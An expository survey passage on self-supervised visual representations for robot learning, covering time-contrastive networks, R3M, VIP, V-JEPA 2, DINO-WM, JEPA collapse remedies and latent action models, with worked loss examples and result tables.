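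Features that maximise forward information can leave out noise that is new at every moment, but they must include a background that moves predictably. When Rakelly and colleagues made the circles in catcher bounce around the screen, forward information still gave useful features. They warn that with a more complicated background, a network of limited size might record the background instead of the fruit. They also suspect, but have not proved, that no smaller set of features would be sufficient for every policy. If they are right, a designer who wants fewer features would have to decide in advance which rewards the features should support. For example, the three codes are enough for catching fruit but don't show which column the paddle is in.

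## Learning from the order of video frames

Inverse dynamics needs a record of the robot's actions, which most video lacks, but every video has its frames in order. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017) trained an encoder on this order in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, then used it to teach a robot arm to pour from a single video of a person pouring.

### One moment from two cameras

Two smartphones filmed each pouring action at the same time. One recorded the view of the person pouring, while someone else moved the other freely around the scene. Each training example contains three frames. The anchor a and the positive p show the same moment from different cameras, and the negative n shows another moment from the anchor's camera. With f for the encoder, training aims for

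‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where α is a margin, set to 0.2. The loss is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right, or zero if the left side is smaller.

Suppose the encoder outputs two numbers, the camera's angle and the level of liquid in the cup. The anchor is (0, 0.5), the positive (1, 0.5) and the negative (0, 0.7), so the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 1.16. If the encoder stops recording the camera's angle, the loss falls to 0.16. If it also triples the scale of the liquid level, the squared distance between the anchor and the negative grows from 0.04 to 0.36 and the loss falls to zero. Training therefore removes the viewpoint, which differs between frames that should match, and magnifies what changes during the action.

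This training doesn't encourage an encoder to represent facts that stay the same throughout a recording. Sermanet and colleagues always took the negative from the same recording as the anchor, so the position of a laptop that nobody moves can't help the encoder tell the two apart. In catcher, this training would encourage an encoder to represent the fruit's height, which changes as it falls. The fruit's column, which the player needs to know, would help only if a recording covered more than one fall.

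### Learning to pour from one video

The encoder started from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, so it was not entirely free of human labelling. The researchers trained it further on 133 recordings of pouring, about 11 minutes in total. To test it, they matched each frame of a new video to the frame with the most similar features in another video, then checked whether five hand-labelled facts agreed. The table gives the percentage of errors:

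| Fact | Random frame | ImageNet features | Trained with one camera | Trained with two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand touches the container | 49.9 | 47.4 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Container is within pouring distance | 48.9 | 45.2 | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| Container's tilt | 74.5 | 71.8 | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Liquid is flowing | 49.2 | 48.8 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| Cup contains liquid | 48.4 | 49.2 | 31.9 | 31.5 |

In the one-camera version, the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negative is a frame from further away in time. Tilt has a higher error partly because it has four possible values, while the other attributes have two. The tilt values are 45 degrees apart, so the test can't show whether the features would distinguish an upright mug from one tilted by 20 degrees.

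For the robot, Sermanet and colleagues trained an encoder on about an hour of video, which included people knocking cups over and robot arms handling them. The reward compared the features wₜ of the robot's camera image with the features vₜ of the same moment in the person's video:

R = −b‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − c√(ε + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

Here b, c and ε are constants. The first term dominates when the features are far apart, and the second keeps the reward sensitive to small differences once they are close. After 10 rounds of 10 attempts, the arm consistently poured most of its beads into the target container. With a different video of a person pouring, it needed 20 rounds.

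The arm failed to learn with the one-camera features, although they had done nearly as well as the two-camera features on most of the five facts. The person's video and the robot's camera showed the scene from different angles, so the features had to match moments across viewpoints. The one-camera features were much worse at aligning two videos in time. Their average error was 25.8% of a segment's length, compared with 18.8% for the two-camera features and 28.1% for random matching.

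### Several frames at once

A single image doesn't show whether a cup is going up or down. Dwibedi, Tompson and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations from Visual Observations*, therefore gave the encoder several successive frames and trained it with the same two-camera approach. They tested it on a simulated cart with a pole attached, using probes that also received the change in the features since the previous moment. With 32 features, using four frames instead of one reduced the probe's mean squared error for velocities from 0.220 to 0.048. The error for positions fell from 0.0052 to 0.0013.

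The extra frames also helped a policy swing the pole upright. Its score rose from 551 to 701 with five frames, while a policy that received the exact state scored 861. With sharper images, the policy scored 759 with a single frame and only 787 with five.

On the pouring videos, a window of 13 frames reduced errors about motion, such as whether the hand was reaching for the container, from 30.2% to 18.3%. The error for the container's tilt barely changed, from 39.5% to 38.7%. Dwibedi and colleagues warn that the features may capture some objects and miss others.

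### Adding people's descriptions

Two synchronised cameras are rare outside a laboratory, while ordinary video is plentiful. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, used Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video from over 70 places around the world. Their loss has three parts, starting with time. From one video they took three frames in order, i, j and k, and from another video a frame x. With s for the negative distance between two frames' features, the loss is

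−log [ exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(i, x))) ]

The loss falls when frame i is closer to j than to the later frame k or the unrelated frame x. Because x comes from another video, properties that stay constant within a scene can now also help reduce the loss.

The second part uses written descriptions of what the person in each clip is doing, such as "putting the apple on the plate". A small network takes the features of the clip's first frame and a later one, along with a description, and scores how well the change between the frames completes the described action. Training makes the score higher for later frames than for earlier ones, and higher for the right description than for a mismatched one. The third part penalises large feature values, which pushes the encoder to set features to zero unless they help with the other two parts.

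R3M is not fully self-supervised, because people wrote the descriptions. Training without them lowered average success from 62.4% to 53.2% on 12 simulated jobs, and from 65.0% to 45.6% on two jobs with a simulated hand. Removing the part of the penalty that favours zeros lowered the 12-job average to 59.4%. Nair and colleagues also took a real arm into a student's apartment and trained policies on the frozen features with 20 demonstrations per job. The arm succeeded in 56% of attempts across five jobs, and in 70% at one of them, pushing a mug to a goal.

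### Distance to a picture of the goal

Nair and colleagues left open whether their features could provide a reward. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, designed an encoder for that purpose and trained it on Ego4D without the descriptions. The user supplies a picture g of the finished job. If D(o) is the distance between the features of image o and those of g, the reward for moving from o to the next image o′ is

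R = D(o) − D(o′)

This works well only if the distance shrinks steadily as the job proceeds. Time-contrastive networks don't ensure that because, as *Manipulator-Independent Representations for Visual Imitation* (2021) points out, their training penalises confusing a frame with the next one as heavily as confusing it with one 50 frames later.

VIP treats any stretch of video as a successful attempt to reach its own last frame, g. With o₀ for the first frame and γ for a constant just below 1, its loss is

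L = (1 − γ) · mean of D(o₀) + log of the mean of exp(1 + γD(o′) − D(o))

The first term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The second term becomes large if a frame is not sufficiently farther from the goal than the next frame. (The paper's final formula swaps the signs of D(o) and D(o′), but its derivation leads to this version.) In the ideal case, D(o) = 1 + γD(o′). With γ = 0.9, frames one, two and three steps before the goal would have distances of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. The feature distance becomes a count of the remaining steps, with each additional step adding a little less.

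Ma and colleagues first used the reward to search for good movements in 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each seen from three camera positions. The search succeeded about 30% of the time, and 44% with more computation. With other encoders, more computation often made the results worse, apparently because the search found movements that scored well without bringing the task closer to completion.

They then trained a real arm on about 20 demonstrations for each of four jobs. Copying every demonstrated action with equal weight succeeded in an average of 33% of runs. Giving more weight to actions with a high VIP reward raised the average to 85%, and raised the success rate for folding a towel from 20% to 90%. Each single-job figure comes from only ten runs. The arm never succeeded when its encoder was trained with the same loss on just the 20 demonstrations, so the videos of people were essential.

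### Two deliveries of coffee

Suppose the robot delivers the mug twice, from the same starting position to the same place on the table, in the same amount of time. The first time, it keeps the mug upright. The second time, it tilts the mug on the way and straightens it at the end, without spilling any coffee.

Under VIP's reward, everything between the first and last image cancels out of the total:

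(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

If the distances are 10, 7, 4 and 0 for the upright delivery, the rewards are 3, 3 and 4. If the tilt makes the mug look less like the goal picture, the distances for the tilted delivery might be 10, 8, 5 and 0, with rewards of 2, 3 and 5. Both total 10, even though the features record the tilt. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards slightly. At 2% per step, the totals are 9.78 and 9.74, so the robot gains almost nothing by keeping the mug upright.

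The reward that Sermanet and colleagues used for pouring compares every moment with a demonstration, so it doesn't cancel in this way. If the person in the video kept the mug upright and the features recorded tilt, a robot that delivered the mug tilted would lose reward throughout. But it would also lose reward for harmless differences, such as taking another route or moving more slowly.

The coffee example is an illustration with invented numbers. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment in which a simulated robot had to push an object to a goal without entering an off-limits zone. They trained an encoder to match corresponding moments in 500 demonstrations and, as in VIP, based the reward on the feature distance to a goal image. In their example videos, this reward was high when the object approached the goal, even if it had passed through the off-limits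 zone.

They also used R3M's features to compare whole videos of a simulated arm with demonstrations. The simulated user wanted the arm to push objects to the goal together rather than one at a time. Over 100 videos, the rank correlation between the resulting reward and the user's own was 0.03, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is limited evidence about whether the features capture the way the arm pushes objects, because the user's reward also depended on how close the objects were to the goal. The R3M reward evidently failed to track that progress too, perhaps because the simulator's images looked unlike the training videos. An encoder trained on 150 of the simulated user's comparisons reached 0.59.

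### Models that estimate progress

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe time-contrastive networks and VIP as early work in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Many newer systems use large vision-language models to estimate how far a task has progressed from a written instruction and images or video of the robot. Designers often still label later frames of successful demonstrations as closer to completion, but some also reverse the videos or cut them short to create examples of lost progress and failure.

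Zhang and colleagues criticise the assumption that a task progresses steadily over time. A robot may spend several seconds aligning a part and then finish the job in one movement, or it may drop the part and have to start again. They add that many models use too few frames to detect slight object motion or an unstable grip.

The newer models can judge outcomes fairly well. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 of them on grading finished attempts from 1 to 5. The best, which the researchers had trained for the task, was off by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In examples from *Robometer* (2026), the estimated progress drops sharply when a robot spills or drops something. Such a reward could penalise a delivery that spilled coffee, but not necessarily one that only tilted the mug.

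*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) warns that a score can keep rising because it tracks motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos. It introduces a test set of 1,117 real-robot videos whose labels withdraw credit when the robot undoes something it had achieved. Each video's overall grade depends on the final state, so both coffee deliveries would get the same grade unless the task required an upright mug. *Event2Reward* (2026) separates normal from suboptimal successes in its training data, which could distinguish the deliveries if whoever labelled the data counted tilting as a fault. Zhang and colleagues note that human annotators can judge qualities that are hard to infer from time alone, such as acceptable contact and unstated preferences, but labelling every moment this way is expensive and subjective.

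## Predicting the features of the next moment

VIP turned the distance between an image's features and those of a goal picture into a reward. A robot can also use such a distance directly, without first learning a policy, if it has a world model, a network that predicts how each possible action would change the features. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a world model that controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

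JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design in which a network predicts the features of what it can't see instead of the pixels.

### Video first, then a robot

The first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video and a million photographs, with no record of anyone's actions. The program divides each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, and hides some of them. The encoder e processes the visible blocks x, and a smaller network, the predictor p, estimates the features of the hidden ones from their positions m. The loss is

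L = ‖p(e(x), m) − ē(y)‖₁

where y is the complete clip, ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. Only the hidden blocks count. A masked autoencoder would have to rebuild their pixels.

V-JEPA 2's largest encoder had a billion weights, and its features were especially good for recognising motion. In a test that depends on movement, small networks trained on the frozen features identified the action in 75.3% of clips, compared with 50.7% for DINOv2. V-JEPA 2 was slightly worse at naming objects in ImageNet photographs, with 84.6% against 86.1%. The two encoders had different training data, so the proxy task may not be the only reason for these differences.

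In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million weights on recordings from Droid, a collection in which people steered a Franka arm by remote control. They used less than 62 hours of it, including failed attempts, and gave the network no information about the arm's intended task. Seven numbers described the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. The predictor used the present features, the gripper's state and the action to estimate the features a quarter of a second later. For a second loss, the researchers fed the predictor its own output and compared the result with the real features two steps ahead, because planning over several steps means predicting from earlier predictions.

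The encoder turns each frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the 196,608 in the image itself, so lack of room would not explain any information the encoder leaves out.

### Planning towards a picture

To give the robot a job, the user supplies an image of the finished scene. The encoder turns it into goal features z_g. With z for the features of the present image and s for the gripper's state, the robot looks for the action a that minimises

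E(a) = ‖p(z, s, a) − z_g‖₁

The search starts with 800 random actions drawn from a bell curve. The predictor estimates the result of each action, and the program keeps the actions with predicted results closest to the goal. It fits a new bell curve to those, draws another 800 actions from it and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the resulting action, takes a new picture and searches again. Each action took 16 seconds to plan and could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres.

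The researchers compared this method with Octo, a policy that had learned by behaviour cloning from over a million demonstrations and then from all of Droid. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory:

| Job | V-JEPA 2 with planning | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
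| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The success rate for placing the cup is higher than for grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The robot also had extra help in the placing jobs, where the user supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination and finally in place. The robot switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps.

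Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning each action took four minutes, even with only a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2, and the robot never placed the cup or the box. With V-JEPA 2 in the same laboratory, it placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%. This is a practical advantage for feature prediction, but the comparison doesn't show how well Cosmos would do with an equally thorough search.

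The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. The predictor has to infer the direction of the arm's axes from the image, often without the arm's base in view. They tried camera positions by hand until one worked. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the feature distance was smallest for a movement of about 5. Errors also accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with each added step. Without the intermediate pictures, picking up and placing an object would require such long-range planning. *AdaJEPA* (2026) proposes reducing prediction errors in a new setting by continuing to train the world model on each new observation between actions.

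### Dropping detail, and dropping everything

The main argument for predicting features is that the encoder can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Suppose the wind is equally likely to blow a leaf to the left or to the right in the next frame. A network that predicts pixels can't avoid errors, because the leaf remains in the target image. In feature prediction, the encoder also produces the target, so it can eliminate these errors by leaving the leaf's position out of the features.

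Unpredictable things can still be useful. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy (2026) gives the example of a traffic light. Its next colour may be hard to predict, but its present colour helps predict whether the cars will stop. In controlled experiments, Levy found that networks could represent an unpredictable feature better when it helped predict others.

An encoder can also eliminate prediction error by outputting the same features for every image, a problem called collapse. Agrawal and colleagues prevented this in their poking robot with an inverse model, and researchers have since developed several other remedies.

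V-JEPA 2 combines a slow target encoder with blocked gradients. Training treats the target features as fixed numbers, so it only adjusts the prediction to match them. The target encoder changes slowly because its weights are a running average of the main encoder's past weights. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the result as a moving target that the predictor must continually follow. This method makes collapse harder to reach but does not penalise it, because constant features would still have a loss of zero.

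Variance terms do penalise it. For each feature, the program measures the standard deviation over a batch of different recordings and adds

max(0, γ − standard deviation)

to the loss, where γ is the smallest spread the designer accepts. If γ is 1, a feature with a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.8, and a constant feature adds the full 1. The encoder could satisfy this term by copying one varying number into every feature, so a second term, for covariance, penalises features that rise and fall together.

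*LeWorldModel* (2026) replaces these with a single term that pushes the features towards a multidimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The encoder and predictor can then learn together from pixels, and the designer adjusts one setting, compared with six in an earlier method.

### A preference for things that stay still

Features can satisfy all these terms and still leave out what the robot needs. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a moving dot. An encoder and a predictor learned from a million short recordings in which a known action moved the dot at each step. The background was visual noise that either changed in every frame or stayed the same throughout a recording.

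When the noise changed in every frame, feature prediction ignored it and recorded the dot. When the noise stayed the same, the features recorded the noise and lost the dot. The loss formula explains why this can happen. Suppose the encoder simply copies the noise:

- The noise is the same in the next frame, so the predictor can repeat its input and make no error.
- The noise differs from one recording to another, so every feature varies enough to avoid the variance penalty.
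- The noise values are independent of one another, so the covariance penalty is zero too.

The total loss is zero, and the features contain nothing about the dot.

In another experiment, each image contained three dots. The agent's actions moved one, another moved at random, and the last stayed where it was during a recording but had a different position in each one. The network received the first image and the actions, and predicted the features of the following 16 moments. A linear probe then read the positions from these features. The table gives its typical error in a square with sides of length 1:

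| Proxy task | Controlled dot | Random dot | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature prediction with variance and covariance terms | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| Feature prediction with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The errors for the random dot matter least, because even a network trained on the true positions reached only 0.180. For the controlled dot, feature prediction with variance terms did worse than no training. The network received the actions, so it could have predicted this dot too. Features that recorded both the controlled dot and the still dot could also have had a low loss, but training evidently favoured the still dot.

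Inverse dynamics had the opposite weakness. On the table with the mug, a laptop that stays still during each recording but moves between recordings resembles the still dot. Inverse dynamics can ignore the laptop, while feature prediction would encourage an encoder to record it but might lose the mug. Reconstruction kept both the controlled dot and the still dot, though these images had no background to compete with them.

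Sobal and colleagues warn that they used only a toy dataset and two kinds of loss. They did not test the slow target encoder that V-JEPA 2 uses. They suspect that similar failures occur in more complicated scenes, where a model trained on driving videos, for example, might record the clouds but not the traffic.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a related failure in planning. In an environment where actions change only a small part of the image, LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. Adding an inverse dynamics loss to the encoder's training raised the success rate to about 30%. The two proxy tasks seem to complement each other here, with feature prediction encouraging predictable features and inverse dynamics encouraging features that respond to actions.

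V-JEPA 2's encoder learned entirely from video, without the help of actions. Rakelly and colleagues proved that this kind of prediction can lose information about things the robot controls, and because the encoder was frozen in the second stage, that stage couldn't have restored anything lost. The arm's results suggest that the features kept at least the gripper's position and a good deal about the objects.

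### Keeping a ready-made encoder

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids collapse by freezing its encoder, DINOv2, and training only a predictor, with a squared-error loss on the features of a later frame. Training can't make the targets constant because the frozen encoder produces them. For the same reason, predicting the future doesn't shape the features in this method.

The researchers trained a separate predictor for each of six simulated environments, mostly on recordings of random movement. Planning towards a goal image succeeded in 98% of attempts at moving a ball through a maze, 96% at going through a door between two rooms and 92% at posing a two-jointed arm. In Push-T, where the agent must push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle, the success rate was 90%. DreamerV3, a world model that learns its features by reconstructing images, did slightly better in the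 maze and the two rooms but reached only 64% with the arm and 30% in Push-T. Zhou and colleagues had trained it without the rewards it normally uses.

They then kept the method and changed the encoder:

| Features | Maze | Two rooms | Arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, separate features for each patch | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2, one set for the whole image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
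| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| Network trained on ImageNet labels | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

The first two rows come from the same encoder with the same weights. Zhou and colleagues believe that summarising the image in one set of features loses the spatial detail the robot needs. The patch features also contain far more numbers, 196 sets of 384 instead of one set.

Also training the predictor to reconstruct pixels lowered success in Push-T from 92% to 80%. The amount of data had a larger effect. Success rose from 8% with 200 recordings to 72% with 5,000 and 92% with 18,500. The method also did much worse when the block had a shape that wasn't in the training data, succeeding in 34% of attempts.

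### Which features make planning succeed

The systems that Assran and Zhou and their colleagues built differ in encoder, predictor, data and search method, so their success rates don't show which part matters. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) varied these one at a time in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* With frozen encoders of the same size, DINOv2 and DINOv3 gave clearly better planning than V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. The researchers think this is because DINO features separate objects more sharply. When a cup moves, only a few patches change, which makes the movement easier to learn.

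V-JEPA 2's strength at recognising motion may have helped it little in this comparison. Terver and colleagues repeated each frame to make a two-frame clip for the video encoders, because this worked best of the options they tried. These clips contained no motion, so the predictor had to infer it from the features of successive frames. This required at least two frames, and planning was much worse when the predictor had learned from only one.

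The complete systems were closer in performance than the encoder test suggests. When placing objects in a simulated kitchen, V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 33.1% of attempts, DINO-WM in 21.7% and the researchers' best design, which uses DINOv3, in 30.7%, with uncertainties of 7 to 8 points. On videos of a real arm, the researchers scored how closely the planned actions matched the recorded ones. Their design scored 48.2, V-JEPA 2 42.9 and DINO-WM 39.4. They had retrained V-JEPA 2's predictor after correcting an error in its two-step loss.

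It is still unclear whether a frozen encoder is better than one trained for the job. *LeWAM* (2026) reports an average planning success of 91.5% over four tasks for an encoder trained together with the world model, compared with 82.7% and 77.7% for two versions of frozen DINOv2. But both versions reduced the image to a single set of features, which had also worked badly for Zhou and colleagues. In the environment where little of the image moves, frozen DINOv2 reached 4.8%, and 16.3% with inverse dynamics losses added, while the encoder trained there with inverse dynamics had reached about 30%.

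Terver and colleagues found that accurate prediction was not enough either, since some models could accurately predict the effects of a long series of actions and still fail at planning. In one set of simulated tasks, the arm came close to its goal and then wavered. Small movements near the goal hardly changed the features, so the distance between the predicted features and the goal's features gave the search little guidance. Adding readings from the robot's joints helped.

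### What counts as close to the goal

A plan can fail because the search misses a good action or because the feature distance ranks a bad one first. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) separates these two causes and gives a simulated door-opening task as an example of bad scoring. Performance can also depend on when the predicted features are compared with the goal. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied robots that plan many steps but carry out only the first few before planning again. Making the comparison at the end of those few steps, instead of at the end of the whole plan, repaired performance on two tasks, including Push-T.

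There is a more basic reason why the distance can mislead. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that the prediction loss doesn't determine the scale or direction of the features. Suppose an encoder e and a predictor p make no errors. For any invertible matrix A, the encoder

e′(o) = A e(o)

and the predictor

p′(z) = A p(A⁻¹ z)

make no errors either. The features contain the same information, but the distances between them have changed.

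Suppose the features of the mug are its distance from the target in centimetres and its tilt in units of 10 degrees, so the goal is (0, 0). One action leaves the mug upright but 2 centimetres short, at (2, 0). Another puts it in place but tilted by 10 degrees, at (0, 1). Their distances to the goal in feature space are 2 and 1, so the robot chooses the tilted mug. If the encoder multiplied the tilt by five, the distances would be 2 and 5, and the robot would choose the upright one. A perfect predictor has zero loss with either scaling.

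Variance terms and Gaussian penalties limit this freedom because they control how widely the features spread. But the spread depends on what varied in the training recordings, which may not be what the user cares about. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested a slow target encoder, variance and covariance terms, and LeWorldModel on a task with cups. All three avoided collapse, but their features mixed tipped cups with upright ones, which the paper identifies as the cause of planning failures. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, similarly warn that the distance between features may not reflect how close an outcome is to the goal. After changing how the features are arranged, they planned more successfully than LeWorldModel.

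Another approach is to also train the encoder on the physical facts needed for planning. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that features can omit these facts even when they avoid collapse, and that adding this training improved both prediction and planning, especially when data were scarce. However, someone has to choose the facts and supply their values, which is work that proxy tasks were meant to avoid.

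A user can show the robot where the mug belongs by photographing it there. The photograph also includes the laptop, the light from the window and perhaps the edge of a sleeve, and it doesn't show which of these the robot should try to reproduce. If the sun has moved since the photograph was taken, the change in the table's brightness may add more to the feature distance than a slight tilt of the mug. The robot would then have little reason to straighten the mug, even if the tilt was the only difference the user cared about.

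## Inferring actions from video that has no action labels

V-JEPA 2's predictor learned the effects of actions from recordings that included the robot's commands, but most video has no action labels. A latent action model is designed to infer the actions from the images alone, using an inverse model and a forward model that are trained together.

The inverse model g receives two successive frames, o and o′, and outputs a short code z. The forward model f receives only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the second frame:

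z = g(o, o′), ô′ = f(o, z), L = ‖ô′ − o′‖²

If the code could hold a whole frame, the inverse model could copy o′ into it and the forward model could copy o′ back out. Designers therefore keep the code small, so that it has room only for what the first frame doesn't reveal. If the robot causes all the unpredictable changes, its action is the most compact record of them.

Suppose the cart on the track can move left, move right or stay, and the code can take three values. The cart is at position 3 in the first frame and 4 in the second. The inverse model outputs the code for "right", and the forward model draws the cart one position to the right. But the loss doesn't require a code to mean the same thing at every position. The code could also be the remainder when the new position is divided by 3. A code of 1 would then mean "right" from position 3 and "stay" from position 4, and the forward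 model could still draw every frame correctly.

### From video games to robot arms

*Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) introduced LAPO, the basis for many later designs. LAPO replaces each code with the nearest entry in a learned list. This step, called quantization, makes the model more likely to reuse the same codes in different situations.

LAPO was tested on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun and Miner. It first learned codes from videos of an expert program playing. A policy then learned to predict the code from the current frame, and a small decoder learned to turn codes into button presses. With fewer than 256 labelled steps for the decoder, the policy matched one trained from scratch with 4 million steps of reinforcement learning. When LAPO's policy was also trained for 4 million steps, it reached the expert's level on average, while the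 policy trained from scratch reached 44% of it.

Adding more labelled steps eventually stopped improving the decoder. Schmidt and Jiang think this is because a code can mean different actions in different situations, as in the cart example, and the decoder receives only the code. In games like Miner, the codes formed clear groups that matched the buttons. The groups were more fragmented in games like CoinRun, where the view moves with the player. There the code also has to include information for the forward model about what has just come into view.

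*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applied the idea to robots in a system called LAPA. According to *From Video to Control* (2026), LAPA trains a vision-language model to predict the code from an image and a written instruction. The model then learns real robot actions and does not use the codes when the robot runs.

*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) reports that LAPA outperformed OpenVLA, a model pretrained on demonstrations with recorded actions, after 272 hours of computation on H100 chips. OpenVLA needed 21,500 hours on the slower A100. Part of this difference may arise because LAPA chooses among 4,096 codes, while OpenVLA chooses among about 72 quadrillion combinations of action values. But LAPA also started from a different model, which had already learned to generate the next frame of a video.

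*From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes how GR00T N1, a later model for humanoid robots, trains on first-person videos of people labeled with the codes, alongside robot data. UniSkill, another later system, also uses the codes while the robot runs, taking them from a video of a person doing the job.

In *LAPT-Scale*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person video, then used its codes to pretrain a robot policy. When they increased the amount of video with codes from 1,000 to 5,000 hours, success on a real robot rose from 63.3% to 85.0%. To preserve fine details of motion, they used codes with continuous values instead of entries in a list.

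### An encoder trained on the robot's own demonstrations

These systems use the codes to train a policy. *DynaMo* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead used a latent action model to train an encoder and then discarded the codes. It trained the encoder on the same demonstrations that the policy would later copy, but without their action labels.

DynaMo predicts features instead of pixels. Its encoder turns each frame into features s, the inverse model compresses the change between successive frames into a much shorter code, and the forward model predicts the next features, ŝ′. The loss is

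L = 1 − cos(ŝ′, s′) + 0.04 · C

where cos is 1 if the predicted and actual features point in the same direction, and C is a covariance term. To prevent collapse, DynaMo also treats the target features as fixed numbers, as V-JEPA 2 does. When the researchers removed this safeguard, performance fell to between 0 and 9% of its usual level. Removing the covariance term did less damage, leaving 59 to 94%.

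The code matters because an expert may push a block either way from the same position. When the forward model did not receive the code, performance fell to 35% of its usual level in a block-pushing task and to 72% in a simulated kitchen.

Cui and colleagues froze each encoder and trained policies on four sets of simulated tasks. The table shows some of the results. Like MoCo, BYOL matches altered copies of an image, but it does not push different images apart.

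| Encoder | Kitchen chores done, of 4 | Blocks in place, of 2 | Push-T, share of target covered | Ten jobs for a simulated arm, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMo | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Random weights | 3.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet labels | 3.01 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| R3M | 2.84 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| BYOL | 3.75 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| MoCo | 3.28 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
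| Time-contrastive, one camera | 2.41 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Masked autoencoder | 2.70 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

DynaMo's advantage is clearest in block pushing and Push-T. The kitchen environment is a weak test of feature quality, because random weights did better there than pretrained ImageNet or R3M weights. In block pushing, the researchers retrieved the images with features most similar to a given frame's. With BYOL, MoCo and time-contrastive features, these images matched the large robot arm very accurately but not the blocks. With DynaMo, they also matched the positions of the blocks and targets.

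The comparison also depends on the type of policy. With a diffusion policy instead, DynaMo and ImageNet features both scored 0.73 on Push-T. The main comparison does not include a policy that trains its own encoder on the demonstrations, a strong baseline in earlier studies.

On a real robot hand, DynaMo succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts at picking up a sponge, picking up a teabag or opening a microwave. MoCo succeeded in 8, R3M in 7 and ImageNet features in 5. Each task had only six or seven demonstrations, and DynaMo started from ImageNet weights. The policy copied the actions from the demonstration frames with the most similar features, so its actions depended directly on which frames the encoder represented as similar. In a small test on a second robot, with five kitchen tasks and five attempts at each, DynaMo succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts and MoCo in 17.

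Adding the true actions to DynaMo's training made little difference in the kitchen and Push-T, and reduced performance in block pushing to 29% of its usual level. Ordinary inverse dynamics, trained on the true actions, matched DynaMo in the kitchen but reached only 54% of its performance in block pushing. One possible reason is that an encoder can identify a push without recording the target areas, which the robot doesn't move. Cui and colleagues suggest that the labels add little because the policy learns from the same actions later.

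### When something else moves

If a person walks past the table while the arm carries the mug, the forward model also has to predict the person's new position in the image. The first frame doesn't show how far the person will go, so that information has to come through the code.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed this problem with a model simple enough to solve exactly. The second observation is the first plus two changes:

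o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change that the robot's action causes and ε is everything else. The inverse and forward models are both linear. If neither change is correlated with the first observation, the loss reduces to

L = mean of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

where D turns the total change into a code, B turns the code back into a change, and I is the matrix that leaves its input as it is. Minimising this loss is the same as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The formula treats q and ε alike.

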